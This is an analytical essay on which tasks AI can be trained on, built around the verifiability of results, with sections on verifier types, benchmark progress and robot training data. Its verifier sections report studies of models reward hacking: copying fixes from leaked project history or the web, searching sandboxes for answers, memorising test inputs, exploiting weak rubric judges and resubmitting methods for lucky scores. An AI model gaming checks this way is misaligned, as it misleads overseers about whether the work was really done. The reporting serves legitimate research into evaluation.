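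Companies can also train a model on their own work. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, recommends that they adapt a capable open model, which he says takes a fraction of the resources needed to build a leading one. Foody runs Mercor, which sells this service. Training a model this way makes most sense for large companies, which can spread the cost over many employees, unlike a laboratory with one technician.

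Learning directly from corrections would suit small employers better, but the corrections are hard to interpret. Douglas said he sometimes rejects Claude's code when it is 90% right and finishes the job himself, and a system that counted this as a failure would learn the wrong lesson. He still expected learning on the job to begin within a year or two. In December 2025 Patel estimated that human-level learning on the job was another five to ten years away, though he has since shortened his forecasts for AI in general.

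### The objection that the world sets the pace

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that developers can collect all the necessary experience in advance. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, he argues that models often have to learn to handle unusual cases "within real organizations doing real tasks". This takes time, because the unusual cases have to occur first and few customers want to be the ones a system makes its mistakes on. He adds that the consequences of errors matter as much as the supply of data. A tool that writes research reports is already useful, he says, while an agent that shops for people is less so, because a mistaken purchase costs money.

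Cotra replied that skills might transfer from settings where data are easy to collect, such as games, code, simulated software and the AI companies' own offices. Narayanan agreed that strong transfer, or very realistic simulations, would count against his view. He would also find it "super convincing" if a small team built a reliable shopping or wedding-planning agent today, even one too slow and expensive to sell.

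Wang and colleagues' results support Narayanan, since practising on imitation websites helped their models little on unfamiliar websites. But that was one experiment with two models, and a wider variety of practice software helped. Cotra's suggestion about AI companies also addresses part of his objection. These companies have engineers, sales staff and purchasing departments, so their models can learn in a real organisation before any customer takes a risk. What the models learn there will be much more useful to other software companies than to a hospital's billing office.

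## How checkable results make a task trainable

Records of past work let a model succeed occasionally, and easy retries give it many chances to do so. Neither helps unless the developer can tell successes from failures. Some results are far easier to check than to produce, which AI researchers call the asymmetry of verification.

Wei's July 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, uses sudoku as an example of a task that is much easier to check than to do. Solving a puzzle means trying many numbers against the rules, but checking a finished grid is trivial. Similarly, a team of engineers might need years to write the code behind Instagram, yet a layperson can quickly tell whether the site works. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and a few tasks take much longer to check. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take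 years to find out whether the diet is good for people in general.

Preparation can make a task easier to check. Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition maths answer trivial to check, and that good test cases let a programmer check someone else's code without reading it. Similarly, an accountant could prepare a correct tax return for an invented taxpayer, which a developer could then compare with a model's attempts. If the return takes five hours at $100 an hour, it costs $1 per attempt over 500 attempts, and further attempts cost almost nothing to check.

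### Verifier's law

From these examples Wei derives "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He adds a prediction that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. "Proportional" is a loose word here, since nobody has a unit for verifiability, but Wei does list five properties that make a task verifiable:

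- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Fast checking: judging a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scalable checking: a developer can judge many solutions at once.
- Low noise: the score closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- Graded reward: a developer can rank many solutions to the same problem, as well as separating right from wrong.

Wei reasons that a neural network learns most when it can make many updates and each update carries a lot of information. Slow checking reduces the number of updates, and noisy checking reduces the information in each one. Graded rewards help because a pass-or-fail score marks a tax return with one wrong line out of 40 the same as a blank one, so the model learns no more from it.

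As evidence, he notes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that nearly all the popular ones have the first four properties. But he says a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. That weakens the evidence, because it leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison.

Wei doesn't score office tasks. Applied to four of them, his list gives roughly these results:

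| Property | Fixing a bug that has tests | Preparing a tax return | Drafting an appeal brief | Choosing a product strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Mostly | Mostly, outside grey areas of the law | No, good lawyers disagree | No |
| Fast checking | Seconds to minutes | Seconds with a correct return to compare, hours without | Months, until the court rules | Years |
| Scalable checking | Yes | Yes, with a correct return | No, the court hears one version | No, the company follows one strategy |
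| Low noise | Fairly, though tests miss some faults | Yes, with a correct return | No, a good brief can lose a weak case | No, luck and rivals affect sales |
| Graded reward | Share of tests passed | Share of lines correct | Only if lawyers rank the drafts | Profit, but only for the strategy tried |

Even after a court rules on an appeal brief, nobody learns whether a different version would have won, because the court rules on only one. A developer could pay lawyers to rank a hundred drafts, but the model would then learn to write what those lawyers prefer, which only partly matches what wins appeals.

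### Five kinds of verifier

The simplest verifier is an answer key, a stored correct result like the one that scored the expense claim. It may reject a correct answer in an unexpected format, and it can't detect bad reasoning that reaches the right figure. It also works only for questions with one right answer, so it can't score most writing.

Unit tests run the model's code on a set of inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones, and the reward is usually 1 only if every test passes. The tests can fail correct code or pass incorrect code, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* shows. The company audited SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of coding tasks drawn from the history of real software projects, after models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate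 review by software engineers found 249. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so working code failed. Others barely checked the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. In a training environment, tests of this second kind would repeatedly reward incomplete work.

A proof checker, such as Lean, takes a mathematical statement and a proof, both written in a formal language, and accepts the proof only if every step follows. Its verdicts contain almost no noise. The weak point is the statement, because a person still has to check that it means what people intended. Describing formally what a payroll system should do can take as much work as writing the system, and nobody knows how to state formally that a marketing plan is good.

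A rubric is a list of criteria with weights, which a second model, the judge, applies to each answer. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the usual formula for the reward:

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the judge decides that the answer meets it and 0 if not. A rubric for a memo on entering a new market might give 5 points for a cost estimate with a source, 3 for naming the main competitors and 2 for saying what would change the recommendation. A memo that meets only the first two criteria scores 8/10, or 0.8. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an answer key is a rubric with a single criterion. A rubric can fail because the judge applies it badly or because it omits something important. The example rubric has the second problem, since a memo could meet all three criteria, score 1 and still recommend the wrong market.

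Human raters accept or reject an answer, or pick the better of two. They can judge work that no program can, but they are slow and expensive. They also have the length bias that Douglas mentioned, and they are inconsistent. In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a software project, to review 47 human-written changes that their projects had previously accepted. They accepted only 68%. They rated the average change as about 90% of the way to acceptable, so much of the disagreement was probably about minor fixes.

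### What a model learns from a faulty verifier

Random mistakes by the verifier do limited harm. If a share p of the model's attempts are correct, and the verifier accepts a wrong attempt with probability a and rejects a correct one with probability b, the average reward is:

a + p × (1 − a − b)

If a verifier rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, the average reward is 0.1 + 0.8p, where p is the probability that the model answers correctly. The reward still rises whenever the model improves, but 20% more slowly than with a perfect verifier, so the developer can compensate with more attempts.

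Systematic mistakes are worse, because training makes any rewarded attempt more likely, however the model earned the reward. For example, a coding task's sandbox might accidentally contain the answer. If the task is easy, the model might solve it properly in 50 attempts out of 100 and find the leaked answer in one, so nearly all the rewards reinforce proper work. If the task is hard, the model might solve it once and find the leaked answer once, so half the rewards reinforce looking for the answer. This suggests that models will learn reward hacking, which means scoring well with the verifier without doing the task as intended, mainly on difficult tasks.

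Something like this happened at the coding company Poolside. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe a model whose score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% over one weekend of training, to about 64%, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard. The model was copying the fixes it was supposed to write from each project's later history, which the sandboxes contained. When the engineers removed the history, they found models searching for the fixes on the code-sharing site GitHub and then elsewhere on the web. Telling the model not to copy solutions reduced the copying but didn't end it. Adams and colleagues concluded that developers have to judge how a model reached its result as well as the result itself.

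*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested whether models search for the answer to a task even when it isn't available. Gui gave 20 tasks from three large open-source projects to eight models from Chinese developers, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline. The sandboxes had no internet access and no trace of later versions of the projects. Nearly every model still searched, first in the project's history and then across the rest of the disk. The searches were concentrated on the harder tasks, and no model searched when the task was to correct a malformed email address in a file header.

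Gui believes that the models picked up the habit in training environments that leaked answers. That fits the arithmetic, but Gui couldn't see how the models had been trained. The count is also broad, since it includes listing the libraries installed on the machine, which engineers often do for honest reasons.

Claude Opus 4.8 showed only one suspect pattern in that test, and Gui considered it ordinary engineering for that task. The model behaved quite differently when it could look up answers. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study for Cursor, which sells a coding tool, Jain had an AI agent audit 731 of the model's attempts at SWE-Bench Pro. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts the model had looked up the fix, usually on the public web. When Jain restricted internet access and removed the project history, the model's score fell from 87.1% to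 73.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

The model had looked up answers to about 55% of all the tasks (63% of 87.1%), yet its score dropped by only 14 points. So it could probably have solved around three quarters of those tasks unaided, and looking up the answers earned the same score with less work.

Reward hacking doesn't require a leak. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 30 pieces of software, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set of tests that combined them. For a database, the visible tests checked joining, grouping and filtering one at a time, while the hidden tests used all three in one query. The specification required features to work both alone and together, so a sound program would pass both sets. The researchers measured the difference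 between the two pass rates.

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap grew by about 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, and it was smaller for stronger models but never disappeared. One agent, asked to write a compiler, produced a 2,900-line table that memorised the test inputs. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad, because an agent that tried and failed to make its features work together would show the same gap. Either way, a firm that relies on the tests gets equally faulty software.

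Code can also pass tests without being what people want. The maintainers in METR's study reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written ones without knowing who had written them. Even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, about half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests were not good enough to accept. Some didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. On average, the AI changes' pass rate on the automated tests was about 24 percentage points higher than their acceptance rate among maintainers.

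The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, and each had one try, without the chance a human programmer would have to respond to a reviewer's comments. METR therefore doesn't regard the result as a limit on what the models can do, but it does show how much a test suite can miss, even in software, where checking is unusually easy. Similarly, an expense claim might have the right total but descriptions too vague for an auditor to accept.

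### Rewards for work without a clean check

Much office work has no answer key or test to train models against, and developers mainly try to get around this with rubrics. In the most informative experiment, reported in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI trained a small model to answer open-ended medical and scientific questions.

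The researchers ran the training with two different judges. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of the criteria in each field. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and counted how many the whole panel rejected.

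| Judge used in training | Medical: new credits the panel rejected | Science: new credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, giving credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right topic.

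A better judge therefore helps a great deal, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a problem it couldn't fix. Strong models preferred the trained model's answers when comparing with the rubrics, but the untrained model's when comparing without them. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The researchers suspect this is because most criteria rewarded an answer for including something, and few penalised it for including too much. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, so the gains there don't rule out this problem. A model trained this way on market-entry memos might learn to write long memos that mention everything.

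Several papers propose ways to make rubrics harder to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a judge known biases so that they can see when a model starts to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* hides a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so that the model doesn't practise against the same rubric twice. This may make a rubric harder to game, but it can't add a criterion that the rubric's writers forgot. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training begins.

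Developers can also combine rubrics with answers that are easier to verify. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which training on both verifiable problems and open-ended questions with rubrics worked better than training on either alone. Many office tasks include both kinds of work. For a tax return, developers can check the figures against an answer key and use a rubric to score the letter that explains them to the client.

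### When checking is as hard as doing

Verifier's law is of little use for office work if most of that work is as hard to check as to do. Yang (2026) gives two examples in *LLM's Verification Problem*. Making sure a translation is right means translating the passage again. Checking a number that a model has pulled from a table in one of a million scanned documents means opening the document and finding the table. Developers often have a second model check the first, but Yang considers this circular. If checking is as hard as doing the task, it's unclear why the second model's opinion should add much confidence.

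Evidence suggests that checking an answer is usually somewhat easier for models than producing one, even without an answer key. *The Future of Facts* (2026) discusses why models recognise correct facts more reliably than they produce them. A verdict is a single choice between true and false, whereas an answer is a long series of choices, any of which can go wrong. *Variation in Verification* (2025) compared two ways of using GPT-4o on 181 maths problems. When GPT-4o solved the problems itself, it used 483 tokens per problem. When it judged a much smaller model's attempts, it used 193 tokens per problem and reached the same accuracy, although the smaller model also used compute to generate its 64 attempts per problem.

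*Hard2Verify* (2025) found that on very difficult mathematics, three leading models judged the steps of their own solutions correctly more often than they had written correct steps. This is only weak evidence that checking is easier than solving, because a judge can match the solve rate without checking anything. If 60% of a model's steps are correct, a judge that approves every step will be right 60% of the time.

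How much easier it is to check an answer than to find one also varies greatly by task. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), several models could often tell whether a proposed gene-reading frame (a stretch of DNA that could code for a protein) was valid, although they almost never found a valid one themselves. To check an answer about a network of electrical resistors, they had to solve the whole problem again, and they made systematic mistakes when they did.

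A better reply to Yang is that developers only have to pay for the hard check once. The United Nations documents that Frey and Osborne mentioned can already serve as an answer key for translation. If clerks find the right number in 10,000 documents, those documents can likewise serve as an answer key for every later document-extraction model. This makes both tasks trainable, but an employer who uses the trained model on new documents has no answer key and would have to pay for checking again.

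Some faults, particularly omissions, remain hard to find even with preparation. A program can check in seconds whether a case cited in a legal brief exists, but checking that the brief has missed no relevant case means searching the case law again. An answer key written by one lawyer will leave out any cases that lawyer missed.

### Physical tasks that are easy to check

The results of physical work are sometimes easier to check than those of digital work. A camera and a simple program can check whether a shirt is neatly folded, and a scale can often detect that a packer has left something out of a box. A legal strategy exists entirely as text on a computer, but lawyers may argue for years over whether it was wise.

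| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | Fixing a bug that has tests, filing an expense claim | Legal strategy, a memo on entering a new market |
| Physical | Folding a shirt, packing a box | Testing a diet, comforting a patient |

Shirt folding and software are about equally easy to check, so verifiability alone doesn't explain why AI should automate software first. The case for digital work coming first also depends on software being easier to retry and having more recorded examples. Wei also attributes the faster progress in the digital world to speed of iteration. If robots ever can practice easily and have enough recorded examples, verifier's law suggests that AI would master folding and packing before legal strategy, even though legal strategy is done on a computer.

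Douglas applied the same reasoning when he told Patel that AI would probably do, or at least greatly assist, Nobel Prize-winning work before it wrote a Pulitzer-winning novel, because scientific work has more layers that people can verify. Writing a novel is entirely digital, while much Nobel-winning science takes place at a laboratory bench.

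## Whether AI has improved fastest at checkable work

If verifier's law is right, AI should have improved faster at digital tasks that can be checked automatically than at those that can't. Comparing these tasks isolates the effect of checking better than comparing software with robotics, because a model can retry a legal memo about as easily as a computer program, and law, like programming, has a large written record.

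### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure of progress on checkable tasks is METR's time horizon, which rates a model by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR estimates how long a human expert takes over each task, has the model attempt the tasks, and fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the expert's time. One way to write such a curve is:

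P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the expert's time, s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If s is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds on 96% of one-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take just under seven hours.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

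The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had enlarged its task set from 170 to 228, but only 31 of those tasks took people eight hours or more. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the published horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if those times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

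Tenfold increases in time horizon also aren't all equally hard for models to achieve. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for models than tasks taking people 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons greatly overstate what models can do at work. Naam used models' scores on a general index of benchmarks to extrapolate a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate for September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure for real work inside the company and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The gap comes partly from the extrapolation, and some of the work employees gave the models may have been impossible.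 Still, Naam makes a good point that benchmark designers prefer tasks a program can mark. That preference excludes legal strategy and the messier parts of programming.

### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematics has the strictest checks because of proof checkers such as Lean. In October 2026, Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on October 6, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, the kind of mistake a proof checker catches. The Xena Project, which works on formal mathematics, found that about 45% of the papers came with code for a proof checker.

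One of the proofs settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, so a fast method probably doesn't exist. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof contains a completely new construction. In November the startup Physical Superintelligence used a non-public Anthropic model to prove a conjecture, co-authored by Aaronson, about the limits of quantum computers. Lean has certified that proof too.

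An easy check doesn't guarantee a solution, though. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. That means the model made progress on about 9% of them. The Hodge conjecture and P versus NP were still open in late November. A proof checker shows where a proof fails and what remains to be proved, which helps a model repair a faulty step, but it can't supply a missing idea. Developers can train the model on easier problems, but the skill may not carry over to the hardest ones.

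Some easily checked office tasks also remain difficult for AI. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating desktop software, taking about 40 minutes per task. Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes, so progress has been quick.

### Research with and without a score

Two studies from August 2026 allow a closer comparison because both concern AI safety research and come from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. A program could score the work in only one of them.

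Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Researchers had already built public benchmarks for these failures. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the improvement carried over to benchmarks the agents had never seen.

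For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method did better on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea.

Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct contest. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods and so includes some luck. But being able to make 150 scored attempts is the advantage of work that is easy to check. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

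The agents did well without much originality. In the work on sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique, which was already in the literature. Starting them from a human researcher's idea made no difference to their results. They also cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

The other study, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), tested models on a kind of judgment that no benchmark can supply. The models had to say which of two AI safety research proposals was better. A model had written the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimated that another researcher would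 agree with the choice of the better proposal 77% of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched about 55 of the 92 labels (60%). Guessing would match about 46, give or take 5, so this is only weak evidence of any skill. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). The two models besides Astra scored near chance.

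These labels record which proposals researchers preferred, and nobody carried out the projects to see which were better. The researchers also agreed only 53% of the time before discussion. Suppose each researcher picks the better proposal with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. Two researchers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 53% when q is about 62%. As the model improved, a reward based on one researcher's judgment would rise only 2q − 1, or about a quarter, as fast as a reward that always identified the better proposal. Training a model on these judgments would therefore be slow even if a laboratory paid for a lot of them.

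Models also struggle to come up with good proposals. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from the literature available in 2025, and *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares these with papers published in the same fields in 2026. The models chose the right topics and methods but rarely proposed the concrete approaches that researchers went on to pursue. In blind reviews, experts rated the AI proposals furthest below the human papers on expected success. This comparison favours the humans somewhat, since researchers are more likely to publish ideas that worked.

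### Professional work graded by people

Most office jobs involve longer pieces of work than choosing between two proposals. OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Experienced professionals wrote tasks from their own jobs, such as drafting a legal brief. Other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In the first results, they rated the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of the comparisons.

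The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published a month later, had very different results. It consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators decide whether a client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

Both tests use human graders, so the lack of an automatic check can't explain the difference in their results. A GDPval task took a professional about seven hours and came with clear instructions and files, while the freelance projects took almost 29 hours on average and often required video or 3D models. Both results are more than a year old, and AI models have improved greatly since.

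In November 2026 SemiAnalysis released its own test, described in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026). Kan and colleagues criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of GDP, because many tasks don't justify the price of the strongest models. Their 206 tasks cover the 11 fields where they expect those models to matter most, including law, finance, biology and chip design. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering, even though software is one of the easiest of the 11 fields to check. So models aren't always strongest at the work that is easiest to check.

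Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that standard benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for those benchmarks. Hong and colleagues instead judge the models' work by hand, to the standard they expect of a person. In October the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%.

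Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six recent models Epoch AI tested in November met its employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. Chen and colleagues' agents were just as unoriginal, but they could use a score to decide when to abandon a method. On Epoch's tasks, the models had to judge for themselves whether a first attempt was good enough, and judged badly.

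### Progress without an automatic check

Models have nevertheless improved at work that is hard to score. In the November results, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, 17 points more than Fable 5.1 had scored a few weeks earlier. If the two rounds are comparable, that is a large gain on tasks that only people can grade. Two Claude models also analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, though not as well as an employee.

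GPT-6.2 Astra, by contrast, scored 65%, the same as GPT-6 Astra, even though it had roughly caught up with Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. This suggests that skill at checkable tasks does not always carry over to other work. Anthropic probably did something in training that OpenAI did not, but neither company has published enough detail to show what.

GDPval scores rose quickly too. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, matched or beat professionals in 39% of comparisons, and that GPT-5.2 did so in 71% that December.

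METR has also begun to test judgment. In September METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on tasks that included a contest to train a small language model quickly, which gives a numerical result, and a task using conceptual arguments that people had rated. In the November update, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks as well as checkable ones, but remained weak at some of the hard-to-score ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

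Models can improve while a result stays at zero. If METR's staff call an evaluation useful only when it is good enough to run, models could go from hopeless to nearly adequate without increasing the number of useful evaluations. Similarly, no model met Epoch's employee standard in November, even though Fable 5.2's average score had risen sharply.

### What else could explain the difference

Checkable skills have also had more money and attention. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, which it said laboratories had explicitly targeted. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems and the code is scored automatically. Developers hadn't concentrated their reinforcement learning on that kind of task. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier scores, so it could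 have missed an acceleration, but the result suggests that automatic checking does little to speed up progress until developers train on the task.

| | Laboratories have worked on it | Laboratories have mostly left it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Programming and competition mathematics: fast progress | WeirdML V2: no acceleration found |
| Hard to check | Professional documents, as in GDPval: fast progress in 2025 | Judging research proposals: near chance |

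Where the table places research proposals is a guess, since laboratories rarely disclose what they train on. With one or two examples in each box, the table is suggestive at best, but laboratories' attention predicts these results better than verifiability does. However, laboratories may have chosen programming and mathematics because the results were easy to check, in which case verifiability still matters as a reason for investment. Developers can also train models on professional documents with rubrics, which provide a partial check.

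Training data is another possible cause. Programming has a much fuller public record than business strategy, so a model might be better at programming even if both were equally easy to check.

Measurement also biases the comparison toward checkable work. A program can score thousands of attempts at a coding task, so even small gains show up clearly, whereas grading by hand is slow and yields a few noisy scores. Models may therefore have improved at judgment without anyone being able to demonstrate it. Scores on checkable work can also overstate progress, because models sometimes pass the tests by looking up the answers.

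An experiment could separate these causes by holding money and data constant. A developer could, for example, train two copies of a model to prepare tax returns with a letter to the client, giving both the same expert examples and computing budget. One copy would use part of its budget to practise against an automatic check of the figures, while the other would use that part for more imitation learning. Accountants would then grade both copies' work on new cases without knowing which copy had done it. If the first copy did much better on the figures but no better on the letters, that would be good evidence that the check made the difference.

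Past cases may provide an easier test of whether checkability speeds up AI progress. When mathematicians translate a new branch of their subject into Lean, computers can check its proofs, while the amount of published work and the commercial demand hardly change at first. If checkability does speed up progress, models should start to improve faster in that branch than in similar branches that nobody has translated. Researchers would need to have people grade the proofs in both branches by hand, so that the new checker doesn't also change how they measure success.

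## Robots: scarce data and slow practice

Some physical work is as easy to check as software, so if robots still lag, the main causes must be scarce recordings and slow, costly attempts. In May 2025, Douglas argued that more recordings would speed up robotics. Companies have since collected far more of them, and there is now some evidence about how much they help.

### What a training example contains

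A robot's training examples come from recordings of people doing tasks. Each example pairs the camera images and the robot's state at one moment with the robot's next action, often written as a set of joint angles (Potter, 2026, *How to Train Your Robot*). The model predicts the action, and training reduces the difference between the prediction and the recorded action. This method, called imitation learning, works much like predicting the next token of a text.

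Some developers record the position of the hands instead of joint angles, so that data from people and different robots can share one format. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes each moment of two-handed work with 16 numbers. For each hand, three give its position, four give its orientation and one gives how far the gripper is open. When the recording shows a person, the gap between thumb and index finger replaces the gripper opening. Each second contains 30 moments, and the model predicts 32 at a time.

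Developers can train a language model on a web page as soon as somebody writes it. An ordinary video of a person folding a shirt contains none of these 16 numbers, so a developer has to measure them during recording or estimate them from the video afterwards.

### How developers collect recordings

The traditional method is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through the task with hand controls, so the recording matches what the robot can do. But every example requires a robot and an operator, and the operator often can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate handwork hard to record. Potter understands that only a fraction of the recordings are useful. In an interview with UC Berkeley News, reprinted in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg says that eight hours of this work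 produce only eight hours of data.

Hand-held grippers let companies collect training data without a robot. A worker does a job with a gripper like the one on a robot's arm while cameras record. The electronics company Xiaomi used this method to collect more than 100,000 hours of recordings in homes, shops, offices and factories. According to *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a vision-language model (one that handles both images and text) then described every short clip in words, which took about two weeks. Because no robot appears in these recordings, Xiaomi needed a second stage of training on about 10,000 hours of other recordings, more than 7,200 of which came from its own robots.

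Developers can also put cameras on people's heads and record them cooking, tidying or assembling things with their own hands. These recordings are the easiest to collect in large amounts but the least like what a robot does. The hand positions are often estimates, and many are inaccurate. Ma and colleagues started with about 104,000 hours from five collections and kept 50,000 after removing clips with hidden hands, sudden jumps or long idle stretches.

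Estimates of hand movements make video more useful for training robots. Ma and colleagues trained models on the same 1,000 hours of video with and without the hand movements, then taught each model to control a simulated robot. In scenes with unfamiliar backgrounds, the model that had learned only to predict the video succeeded about 13% of the time, however long it trained. A model that had also learned the movements for half of the footage reached 40%. This supports Goldberg's doubts about YouTube. He estimates that it holds about 35,000 years of video, but nobody can yet recover precise finger movements from most of it.

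Simulated robots can produce any amount of data, though how well it matches the real world depends on the task. Robots already in use produce realistic data at no extra cost, but most industrial robots repeat the same few movements, and their owners save little of the data.

The table below lists equipment prices alongside the robotics company Skild AI's own ratings of each kind of data, from its *Introducing S1*. The prices are for open designs listed in the robotics newsletter topicqueue's *NVIDIA Puts a 4B World Model on the Robot* and *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*.

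| Source | Equipment | Likeness to the robot | Variety | Ease of collecting more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | About $14,000 for a two-armed rig | High | Low | Low |
| Hand-held gripper | About €490 | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Head-mounted camera | Under $200 in parts | Low | High | High |
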